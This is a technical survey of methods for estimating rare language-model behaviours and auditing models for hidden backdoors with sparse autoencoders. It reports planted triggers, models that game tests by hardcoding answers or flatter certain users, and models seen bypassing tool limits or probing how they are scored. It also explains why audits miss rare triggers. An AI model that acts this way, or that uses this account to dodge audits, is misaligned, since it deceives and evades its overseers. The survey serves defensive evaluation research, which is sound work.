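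Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling over complete answers to estimate how often a model's randomly sampled answers to a fixed query are harmful. To make harmful answers more common, they steered the model away from refusing by adding a vector to its activations, then reweighted the answers to match the original model's probabilities. They also sampled some tokens from the original model, or mixed its probabilities with the steered model's, so that every answer the original could give remained possible.

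Llama-3.1-8B was trained to refuse harmful requests, but it still occasionally answers them. When it gave only its single most likely response, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. With 10,000 random samples per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling matched the rates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities near 10⁻⁴. Estimates much lower than that couldn't be checked this way, because 10,000 plain samples are too few to measure a rate of 10⁻⁶.

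### Extrapolating from activations

An importance sampler has to find inputs that produce the rare output, and sometimes that is practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

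Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token. The simpler of its two versions, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit and assumes this gap is normally distributed.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activations from which the model computes its logits. It first whitens them, rescaling them so that different directions are uncorrelated. It then splits each activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, and combines every part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The method assumes that the part and the remainder are independent, which whitening doesn't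 guarantee.

To score the methods, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. The averages over the eight distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
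| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for plain sampling. Both importance samplers beat both extrapolation methods, QLD and GLD, and GLD was barely better than the constant guess. More samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it was still worse than the importance samplers, so its independence assumption must have been wrong.

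### How the scoring hid estimates of zero

The importance samplers' lead depended on a correction. They often found no input that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring it, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss. An estimate of zero thus became b, which was a reasonable guess.

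Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that choosing these constants requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They replace the loss with one that stays finite at zero. For a true probability P and an estimate E, it is

P^(α−2) × ∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from P to E

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. With α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor give nearly the same loss, about 3 for a factor of ten. A higher α penalises underestimates more, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

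They reran the test on the same models, inputs and reference probabilities without correcting the estimates. With α = 1.5, the average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Parulekar and Liu's method | 17 | 51 | 28 |

QLD now beats both importance samplers by a wide margin. Part of this may be because Parulekar and Liu fixed an error in the public QLD code, but most of it probably comes from the importance samplers' estimates of zero. At their setting of ε, an estimate of zero for a token with probability 10⁻⁷ incurs a penalty of about 330. That penalty depends on ε, so the size of the importance samplers' losses is somewhat arbitrary. But they did fail on the rarest tokens, where a search that found nothing often returned a probability of zero for something that does happen.

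### Multilevel splitting

The method in the last row of the table is a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. To reach a high score, an input must first reach a moderate score, then a higher one, and so on. The event's probability is the probability of reaching the first level, times the probability of reaching the second given the first, and so on up to the last.

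Parulekar and Liu apply this to activations rather than text. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target wins when the score reaches zero. Their algorithm, GA-AMLS, repeats the following steps:

1. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top 40% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
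4. Move each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
5. Raise the level and repeat until it reaches zero.

Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.4, so it is about 10⁻⁸ after 20 rounds and reaches 10⁻⁹ after about 23. The random steps favour activations that are likely under a distribution fitted to 65,536 real ones, so the copies don't simply drift towards whatever maximises the score.

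The choice of that distribution strongly affects the estimates. GA-AMLS uses a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are more likely. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 target tokens on inputs of random hexadecimal characters and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. They found 11 with a normal distribution, six with tails thinner than their usual setting, one with the usual setting and none with heavier tails. The normal approximation failed in the same way for latents in ESM3.

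Repeating a run doesn't reveal this error. For a typical token, five runs of GA-AMLS differed by at most about 0.1 orders of magnitude, but errors across tokens had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. An estimate can therefore barely change between runs and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Tests suggested that the main cause of the error was the fitted distribution rather than too few random steps.

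Which method is better also depends on how harmful underestimates are compared with overestimates. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while GA-AMLS is closer on average but sometimes far too low. With α = 2, the loss can be nearly 1,000 for a thousandfold underestimate but only about 6 for a thousandfold overestimate. QLD then has the lower average loss on all three models, with 8 against 670 on the one-layer model. Someone looking for catastrophic behaviour may prefer QLD because it tends to overestimate. QLD is also 300 to 400 times faster per token.

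The comparison is less reliable for the lowest probabilities because the reference values are imprecise there. A probability of 10⁻⁹ is estimated from about four cases in 4.3 billion, so its standard error is nearly half its value. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets with fewer than 20 cases, GA-AMLS no longer had a consistent lead with α = 1.5, but it still beat QLD when the score gave more weight to the rarest remaining tokens. All of these results concern single tokens, artificial inputs and models with at most four layers.

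Splitting can also work without access to a model's activations. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate each prompt from a short list of normally distributed random numbers, using the token embeddings of a separate model. They then vary those numbers to find prompts that produce longer or more repetitive answers. They applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. The estimated probabilities changed substantially when they used a different model to generate the prompts. They say the figures are useful for comparing models on a common set of prompts but don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

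### Forecasting from an evaluation to deployment

A developer may want to know whether any of 100,000 future queries will produce a dangerous answer when none of 1,000 test queries did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, gets more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴.

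They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, they assume that

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

and fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Extending it gives the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three types of distribution, and a straight line corresponds to the Gumbel type.

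In terms of probabilities, the line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues the pattern:

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability reached | Source |
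|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the top few scores. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the last figure would be 0.003, about six times lower.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and measured how likely four Claude models were to reply with a specific harmful sentence. They then used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the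 time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Some errors were much larger than the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that percentage covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger evaluations reduced the mean error, which fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000 for a deployment of 10,000 queries.

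They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would contain the harmful sentence. That chance can be high even if no single query is very likely to produce the sentence, because many small probabilities add up. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, against 2.5 for the simpler method.

In another test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no test prompt had given the misaligned answer a probability above 0.5, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average. The researchers point out that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended situations.

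The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation, while real deployments can involve billions of queries. The evaluation and deployment queries also came from the same distribution, so the results don't show how accurate the forecasts would be if users changed their behaviour.

### When the evaluation lacks a kind of query

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) attributes some of the error in these forecasts to random noise in the top scores. When the line is fitted in the usual way, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which is consistent with the finding that only 34% of Anthropic's forecasts were underestimates.

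Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low, depending on whether the highest scores grow faster or more slowly than a straight line. The most serious error occurs when the evaluation misses a rare, risky kind of query that appears in deployment. The line then describes only the common kinds, so the forecast is too low.

In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. An evaluation of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. If a model's scores on common inputs barely predict its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can solve this problem.

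Forecasts can also be too low for real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's forecasts were less often too low, perhaps because its queries for each substance came from one set of instructions to one model and so were probably less varied than messages from real users.

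Their solution is to train the model until its tail follows the line, using the forecast error as the loss. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The training makes a model more predictable, but it doesn't help measure the model as it was before training. A model could also learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by revealing a password later in its reply. They found no such leaks after training in 8,064 longer replies from each of the larger models they tested.

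### Bounds and extrapolations

Of these methods, only plain sampling gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability without knowledge of where the behaviour can occur, though it requires independent inputs from a stated distribution.

| Method | What a low estimate depends on | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | independent inputs from the stated distribution | yes |
| Importance sampling | the new distribution reaching every important kind of case | only with a known limit on the weights |
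| Multilevel splitting | the copies finding every important route to the event | no |
| Activation extrapolation | independence or a normal tail | no |
| Extreme-value forecast | a straight tail and an evaluation that contains every important kind of query | no |

Importance sampling guarantees a lower bound on a behaviour's probability. Its estimates are correct on average and never negative, so by Markov's inequality they exceed 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a lower bound with 95% confidence. This bound can show that a behaviour is possible and not too rare, but an auditor who wants to rule a behaviour out needs an upper bound.

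An upper bound requires a limit on the weights. If no input that could cause the behaviour has a weight above W, and none of n draws causes it, the probability is below 3W/n with 95% confidence. In the example with three tokens, a researcher who knew that all three had to be "red" to cause the behaviour could use W = 8 × 10⁻⁹. After 8,000 draws without a hit, the bound would be 3 × 10⁻¹². Without that knowledge, the researcher would have to use the largest weight of any input, which is about 8. The bound would then be 0.003, eight times as high as the bound from plain sampling.

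Methods other than importance sampling face the same difficulty. Suppose one of a billion equally likely inputs triggers a behaviour, and the model's responses to the others give no hint of which one. Each new query then has about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding that input, however the researcher chooses the queries. A method can do better only by assuming that the rare cases resemble the common ones in some way.

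Multilevel splitting in its ideal form is also correct on average, but only for the distribution it samples from. GA-AMLS samples from a fitted distribution of activations, which may include activations that no text can produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and "not certified bounds". *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates errors more carefully for complete answers. Such calculations can show how much an estimate varies by chance, but they can't account for kinds of input that the search never reached.

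### Applying the methods to a silent latent

These studies estimate the probabilities of outputs, not of latent firings, so we can only infer how their methods would work on a latent. A latent is in some ways easier to study, because its pre-activation can serve as the score that several of these methods require.

Importance sampling needs the exact probability of each passage, which nobody knows for natural text. A researcher could instead use text generated by a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every passage it writes. Adding the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations might steer it towards text on which the latent fires. Angell and colleagues mention autoencoders as a way to steer a model towards rare outputs. The researcher would then run the unmodified model on the generated text, record the firings and reweight them. This would estimate the latent's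 density in generated text rather than natural text, and the steering would work poorly for a latent with a meaningless decoder direction.

Testing a whole dictionary this way would take too many passages. At 65,536 passages per latent, the roughly 22 million silent latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder would need about 1.4 trillion. Testing a shortlist of a few hundred latents with small margins is more realistic.

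**Activation extrapolation** takes little compute, because one set of activations serves every latent. Fitting a normal distribution to the pre-activations is the equivalent of GLD, which did little better than guessing. QLD would need to split activations along a different direction than usual. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent fires whenever the activation reaches far enough along one direction, and QLD's usual rule would pick exactly that direction (after whitening). The remainder would then have no effect on whether the latent fires, so recombining the pieces would give the same estimate as plain sampling. Splitting along a direction at 45 degrees to it would let both pieces contribute equally. Even then, QLD could only build new activations from pieces of the sampled activations.

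**Multilevel splitting** would probably be most useful on text. A researcher could start with 2,000 generated passages, keep the 40% with the highest pre-activations, copy them, and have a language model rewrite parts of the copies. The researcher would reject rewrites whose pre-activations fell below the cutoff for that 40%, using an acceptance rule that keeps the passages representative of the original distribution. A successful search would produce passages that make the latent fire, which an auditor could read. But the method relies on the pre-activation rising gradually as the text approaches what the latent detects. If half of a trigger phrase raises the pre-activation no more than ordinary text does, selecting passages by pre-activation won't move the search towards the full phrase.

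An extreme-value forecast needs only the highest pre-activations from a sample the researcher has already run. Suppose a latent activates when its pre-activation exceeds zero, and that one token in a million has a pre-activation above −2 and one in 10 million is above −1.4. The pre-activation rises by 0.6 for each tenfold increase in rarity. If this trend continues, reaching zero takes another 1.4/0.6 = 2.3 factors of ten, so the latent should activate on a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of tokens. A normal distribution through the same two points gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the shape of the tail makes little difference to this short extrapolation. It could change a longer one by many orders of magnitude. Neighbouring tokens often have similar pre-activations, so it would be safer to use only the highest value from each document and forecast how many documents activate the latent.

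This forecast has the same weakness that Schwarzer and Niekum found in forecasts of outputs. If the sample lacks the trigger phrase that a latent detects, the line estimates only how often unrelated text will make the latent fire.

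## Whether a rare dangerous behaviour could be recorded as absent

Suppose a coding assistant adds a security flaw to its code whenever a query contains a certain phrase, and one query in 100 million contains it. An audit of 100,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of including a case, while a billion queries after release would include about ten. An auditor who finds nothing can report, by the rule of three, that the behaviour affects at most 3 in 100,000 queries. That limit still allows 30,000 cases in a billion queries, so it would be a mistake to shorten the result to "the model doesn't do this".

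A sparse autoencoder could help in principle, because a latent for the phrase would be in the dictionary whether or not anyone typed it. But an auditor would notice that latent only if several conditions were met.

### From the behaviour to the audit report

If queries average 100 tokens, the audit covers 10 million tokens. A latent for the phrase that fires on one token per occurrence would then have a density of 10⁻¹⁰.

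| Step | What can go wrong | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training the autoencoder | No latent learns to detect the phrase | An even chance of having one would take about 10 billion live latents |
| Recycling silent latents | Training flags the latent as dead and resets it | A window of 102 million tokens would flag it 99% of the time |
| Choosing the sample | No query contains the phrase | 99.9% likely |
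| Applying the firing rule | The phrase appears, but the pre-activation stays below the threshold | Depends on the wording and the threshold |
| Labelling the latents | The software skips latents that never fired | Certain, if the software works this way |
| Reading the report | Someone takes "no latent fired" to mean "no such behaviour" | Depends on the reader |

The figures for training and recycling assume that the phrase is as rare in the autoencoder's training text as in the queries. The estimate of 10 billion latents is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates from the link between concept frequency and dictionary size that Templeton and colleagues measured on much more common concepts.

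The audit's success depends most on the sample. If every other step had a generous 90% chance of going well, and these chances were independent, the audit would succeed about 0.06% of the time. If the auditor happened to write a prompt containing the phrase, the success rate would rise to 59%.

The behaviour might be noticed even without a latent for the phrase. When the assistant writes the flaw, more common latents for insecure code may fire, and a programmer might spot the flaw by reading the code. But these clues also appear only when a query contains the phrase.

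### Features that no latent represents

Chris Olah of Anthropic extended his 2024 argument about San Francisco's coffee shops to people and memorised text. Claude had learned who he was, but the dictionaries of the time were far from having a latent for him. Models may also have features that each help to recall one memorised passage, and there could be a huge number of these, each extremely rare. Olah suggested that such features might be the vast majority, and that researchers may never be able to extract features below a certain frequency, which he compared to dark matter.

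The main question is whether dictionary learning can become orders of magnitude more efficient. Olah thought this was possible but very uncertain. Training methods have improved since then, but the best results on rare planted features are for those that fire at least once in 2,000 samples.

Olah also considered the rarest features less important because they are uncommon. That is reasonable for explaining what a model usually does. A safety auditor also has to consider how much harm each case does, so ten cases in a billion queries could matter a great deal.

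Safety-related latents may not reappear in a wider dictionary. Soon after Templeton and colleagues published their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, an outside researcher took 22 safety-related latents listed for their 1-million-latent dictionary and looked for counterparts among those listed for the 34-million-latent one. The researcher found counterparts for 7 and none for the other 15.

The check compared only the published lists of latents, which a commenter said were probably not exhaustive. The commenter gave an 80% chance that at least some of the missing latents would be found in the full dictionary, so the 15 may not have been lost. Someone with access to both dictionaries could settle the question by taking passages that activate each of the 22 latents and checking whether any latent in the larger dictionary fires on them.

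### Latents without labels

Auditors can't read millions of latents, so they search short descriptions of them. Labelling software uses a language model to write each description from the passages on which the latent fired, so there is nothing to describe if the latent did not fire.

A developer who works on Delphi, open-source labelling software from the research group EleutherAI, wrote in an online discussion that, as far as they knew, it silently excluded all dead latents. A proposed code change would log the exclusion more clearly. The developer's remark was informal and concerned one program at one time, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

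If labelling software skipped every latent that did not activate on Templeton and colleagues' evaluation sample, about 22 million of the 34 million latents in their largest dictionary would have no label. An auditor who searched the labels for "backdoor" and found nothing would have covered only about a third of the dictionary.

Average quality scores can also hide rare latents. The same developer wanted to weight each latent's interpretability score by how often it fires, so that a dictionary couldn't score well by packing many meanings into a few frequent latents. This is sensible for judging a whole dictionary, but a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ would count for a ten-thousandth as much as one with a density of 10⁻³, so rare latents would barely affect the average.

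A silent latent can still get a rough label from its decoder direction. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gave an auditor either descriptions of selected latents or the tokens most similar to their decoder directions. Finding those tokens requires only the weights. However, the paper applied this method to active latents, and a latent that died before learning a useful decoder direction would give arbitrary tokens.

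### A planted trigger that the autoencoder never saw

Researchers can test an audit by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the audit finds it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German after a particular three-word Latin phrase. They trained autoencoders on 4 billion tokens of text in which triggered examples made up 1%, 0.02% or none of the data. They scored each latent on how well it separated 5,000 triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text.

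For the model with 8 billion parameters, the best latents had these F1 scores:

| Triggered examples in training | French, layer 15 | German, layer 15 | French, layer 26 | German, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.17 | – |

The figures for 1% and 0.02% are for JumpReLU autoencoders.

The results at layer 15 are encouraging because even autoencoders that had never seen the trigger had latents that detected it fairly well. This may be because the trigger uses the model's existing mechanisms for French and German, so an autoencoder doesn't need a latent for the phrase itself.

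A real auditor would have had a harder time finding these latents. Antoun and colleagues scored the dictionary on prompts that contained the trigger, which an auditor who didn't know the phrase couldn't do. They also report the best result from several autoencoders with different settings. With 0.02% triggered examples, the best F1 for French at layer 15 was 0.95, but the median across autoencoders was 0.32. An auditor without the trigger couldn't tell which autoencoder was best. Even 0.02% is 20,000 times the frequency of the phrase in the coding example.

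Some dictionaries also failed to capture most of the mechanism that caused the behaviour. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from certain trigger-free autoencoders, the model switched to French on only 16% of triggered prompts and never switched to German. The same thing happened with some autoencoders trained on the 1% mixture, even though they had latents that detected the trigger perfectly. All the JumpReLU autoencoders had a target L0 of at most 5, so dictionaries with many more active latents might preserve more of the mechanism.

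Autoencoder training didn't converge reliably for a model with 24 billion parameters, and the researchers couldn't repeat the analysis. An audit can therefore fail during autoencoder training, before anyone examines the latents.

### Blind audits of 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to a real audit. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate each model without telling it what to look for. The agent could always chat with the model, and in some runs it had an additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

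The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

The autoencoder did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose active latents pointed it towards AI governance. If the autoencoder made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur less than 1% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this model out of 56, which weakens that evidence, but the latents did match the behaviour. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

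Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Neither the autoencoder nor any other tool that used the model's internals helped find this behaviour. The autoencoder tool ran on 50 generic prompts, and a latent about Anthropic staff was unlikely to fire on them. Even a behaviour that affects one prompt in 100 has only about a 39% chance of appearing in 50 random prompts.

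In a third case, the agent didn't use a clue it was given. The model hardcoded answers to test cases when it couldn't solve a programming problem. The autoencoder's results included latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger agent might have followed the clue.

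The misses demonstrated in these experiments involved missing inputs, weak detectors and evidence that the investigator didn't understand. None of the experiments shows that training erased a working detector for a dangerous behaviour, or that labelling software dropped the one latent that mattered. Both could happen, but that is inferred from firing rates and from how the software works.

### Errors in one direction

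Random sampling doesn't bias the estimated rate of a behaviour, but when the behaviour is rare, almost every individual estimate can be too low. Suppose 1,000 assistants each add the security flaw in one query per 100 million, and a separate audit randomly samples 100,000 queries for each. About 999 audits would find no cases. About one would find a single case and estimate a rate 1,000 times too high, which would bring the average estimate to the true rate.

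In the other steps of the audit, a missing latent, a reset, a high threshold or a skipped label can hide a behaviour but can't make it look more common. False alarms also occur, as when a latent for deception fires because the model is processing a novel about a liar. Reviewers can remove these by reading the passages, but they don't check silent latents in the same way, so their corrections also lower the count.

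The failures also tend to affect the same behaviours. When a phrase is rare, the autoencoder has few examples to learn from, the latent for that phrase is more likely to be silent during training, and the phrase is less likely to appear in the sample. An audit that usually catches common problems may therefore miss almost all rare ones.

Repeating the audit with 100,000 new random queries would double the chance of seeing the flaw to 0.2%. Running the same queries again would add almost nothing.

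### How Anthropic uses latents before release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) was the company's first to include evaluations that used mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. By February 2026, Anthropic was testing autoencoder latents as a practical tool in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

In April 2026, Anthropic used latents to search Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts on a large scale. The researchers started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). They found matching latents using pairs of contrasting examples, and added others they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

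The researchers then recorded each latent's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which the latent had fired for an uninteresting reason. The researchers read the most concerning clusters themselves.

In one transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. In another, latents for snooping and for bypassing security fired as the model got around the limits of its tools to run shell commands. Anthropic describes these as a few of many examples. They show that latents can lead researchers to bad behaviour, but not what share of that behaviour researchers find this way.

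The percentile rule is sensitive to rare latents. If a latent fires in fewer than 1% of the calibration transcripts, its 99th percentile is zero, so any firing exceeds it. Researchers are more likely to miss rare behaviours at the start, when they choose the concepts and need examples that activate the latents, or at the end, when a single odd transcript might not be in a cluster that anyone reads.

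Anthropic also acknowledges that tests before release may be too small to catch an action that a model takes very rarely.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that appears only in certain contexts from misalignment present throughout a model's behaviour. The company claims that severe unknown misalignment of the pervasive kind is very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The distinction is sensible because ordinary testing is much better at finding a problem that shows up everywhere.

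### Provoking the behaviour

Auditors can test for a behaviour they suspect, however rarely ordinary traffic would trigger it. If they suspect that a model writes insecure code for certain customers, for example, they can send it requests written as if from many kinds of customer and compare the code it produces.

An auditor can find a behaviour without knowing its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a model that flattered Anthropic's staff, and one of their tools had it write the user's side of the conversation. Imitating its training data, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The auditing agent followed up, and with this tool it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

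Training can make hidden behaviours much harder to detect. On models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then penalised for confessing it, success averaged 22% across tools, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that fixed sets of test prompts never detected a narrow hidden behaviour when auditors didn't know whom it favoured, and that no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts when they did.

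A meaningless trigger is even harder to find, because nothing about the behaviour suggests what to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and trying them all at a million prompts per second would take about four years. Neither multilevel splitting nor extreme-value forecasting helps if a partly correct phrase has no more effect on the model than ordinary text.

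### Probes, leftovers and clean copies

Auditors who already have examples of a behaviour can train a probe, a supervised classifier that reads the model's activations directly. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on autoencoder latents didn't outperform probes, even when examples were scarce or labels contained errors. They argue that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to specify.

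This division of labour is reasonable for behaviours that appear in the data. Neither method helps with an unknown behaviour that has a rare trigger, because there are no examples to train a probe on and no firings that would lead a researcher to notice a latent.

A probe also needs a very low false-positive rate to be useful on rare behaviour. Suppose a probe runs on a billion queries after release and detects 60% of the ten security flaws. It has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one. But if it wrongly flags one query in 10,000, it produces 100,000 false alarms, or nearly 17,000 for each flaw it catches. Monitoring after release reaches cases that a small audit can't, but someone has to separate them from the false alarms, and by then the flawed code may be in use.

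Auditors can also examine what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested this on two language models given three harmless hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. The researchers reconstructed the models' activations using a reference dictionary that didn't cover these objectives, then trained a new autoencoder for each objective on the part the dictionary missed. The latents selected from these new autoencoders were on average 5 to 22 times as active on answers that showed the objective as on matched controls. Suppressing them reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none.

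This is good evidence that a behaviour missing from one dictionary can be recovered from that dictionary's reconstruction error. But the new autoencoders were trained on answers in which the models were already pursuing the objectives. The reconstruction error on ordinary queries would contain nothing about a trigger that never appeared in them.

Comparing a suspect model with a clean copy removes much of the irrelevant activity. The method in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs both models on the same triggered prompts and selects the latents whose activations differ most. It suits investigators who already know a trigger and want to understand or remove the backdoor.

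Using several methods reduces the risk only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each miss half of all hidden behaviours would together miss one in eight. But if all three use the same 100,000 queries, and no query contains the phrase that triggers a behaviour, all three will miss it. A team with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a new source of queries than from another way of analysing the old ones.

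### Reporting a negative result

A negative report should let readers work out what the audit could have missed. For the coding assistant, it might read:

The auditors ran 100,000 queries, drawn at random from one month of deduplicated coding requests. The sample contained no requests in Arabic. They found no case in which the model added a security flaw on purpose, but in a separate test their method caught only 60 of 100 planted cases. At that detection rate, the behaviour could affect up to one query in 20,000 (95% confidence), if the queries are independent and future requests are similar. Of the dictionary's 1 million latents, 20,000 never exceeded their JumpReLU thresholds and have no labels.

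The limit of one in 20,000 takes imperfect detection into account. If a method catches a share s of the cases it encounters, the rule of three becomes

upper bound = 3 / (s × N)

With s = 0.6 and N = 100,000, the bound is 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁵ for a perfect method. At the higher bound, a billion queries could include up to 50,000 cases. Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones, so the true bound could be higher.

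A statement that some latents are silent needs a separate upper bound on how often they could still fire. For a dictionary of 1 million latents tested on 10 million independent tokens, the bound that holds for all silent latents at once is 1.7 firings per million tokens. The bound is much weaker if firings cluster within queries. The report could also list the silent latents whose pre-activations came closest to the threshold, so that others could test them on different text.

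The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 puts certain rare behaviours, such as working around safety classifiers, at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It also says that monitoring "did not find any instances" of overtly malicious actions, which is more careful than saying that there were none. But it doesn't give the number of completions, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of such actions. With 10 million independent completions and a monitor that caught every case, the bound would be 300 cases per billion. With 100,000 completions, it would be 30,000 per billion.

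The problems an audit finds are also evidence about those it missed. Suppose the auditors see five different kinds of dangerous behaviour in the 100,000 queries, each exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next query has about a 5 in 100,000 chance of showing a kind they haven't seen. Over a billion similar queries, they should expect about 50,000 cases of behaviours their report doesn't mention.
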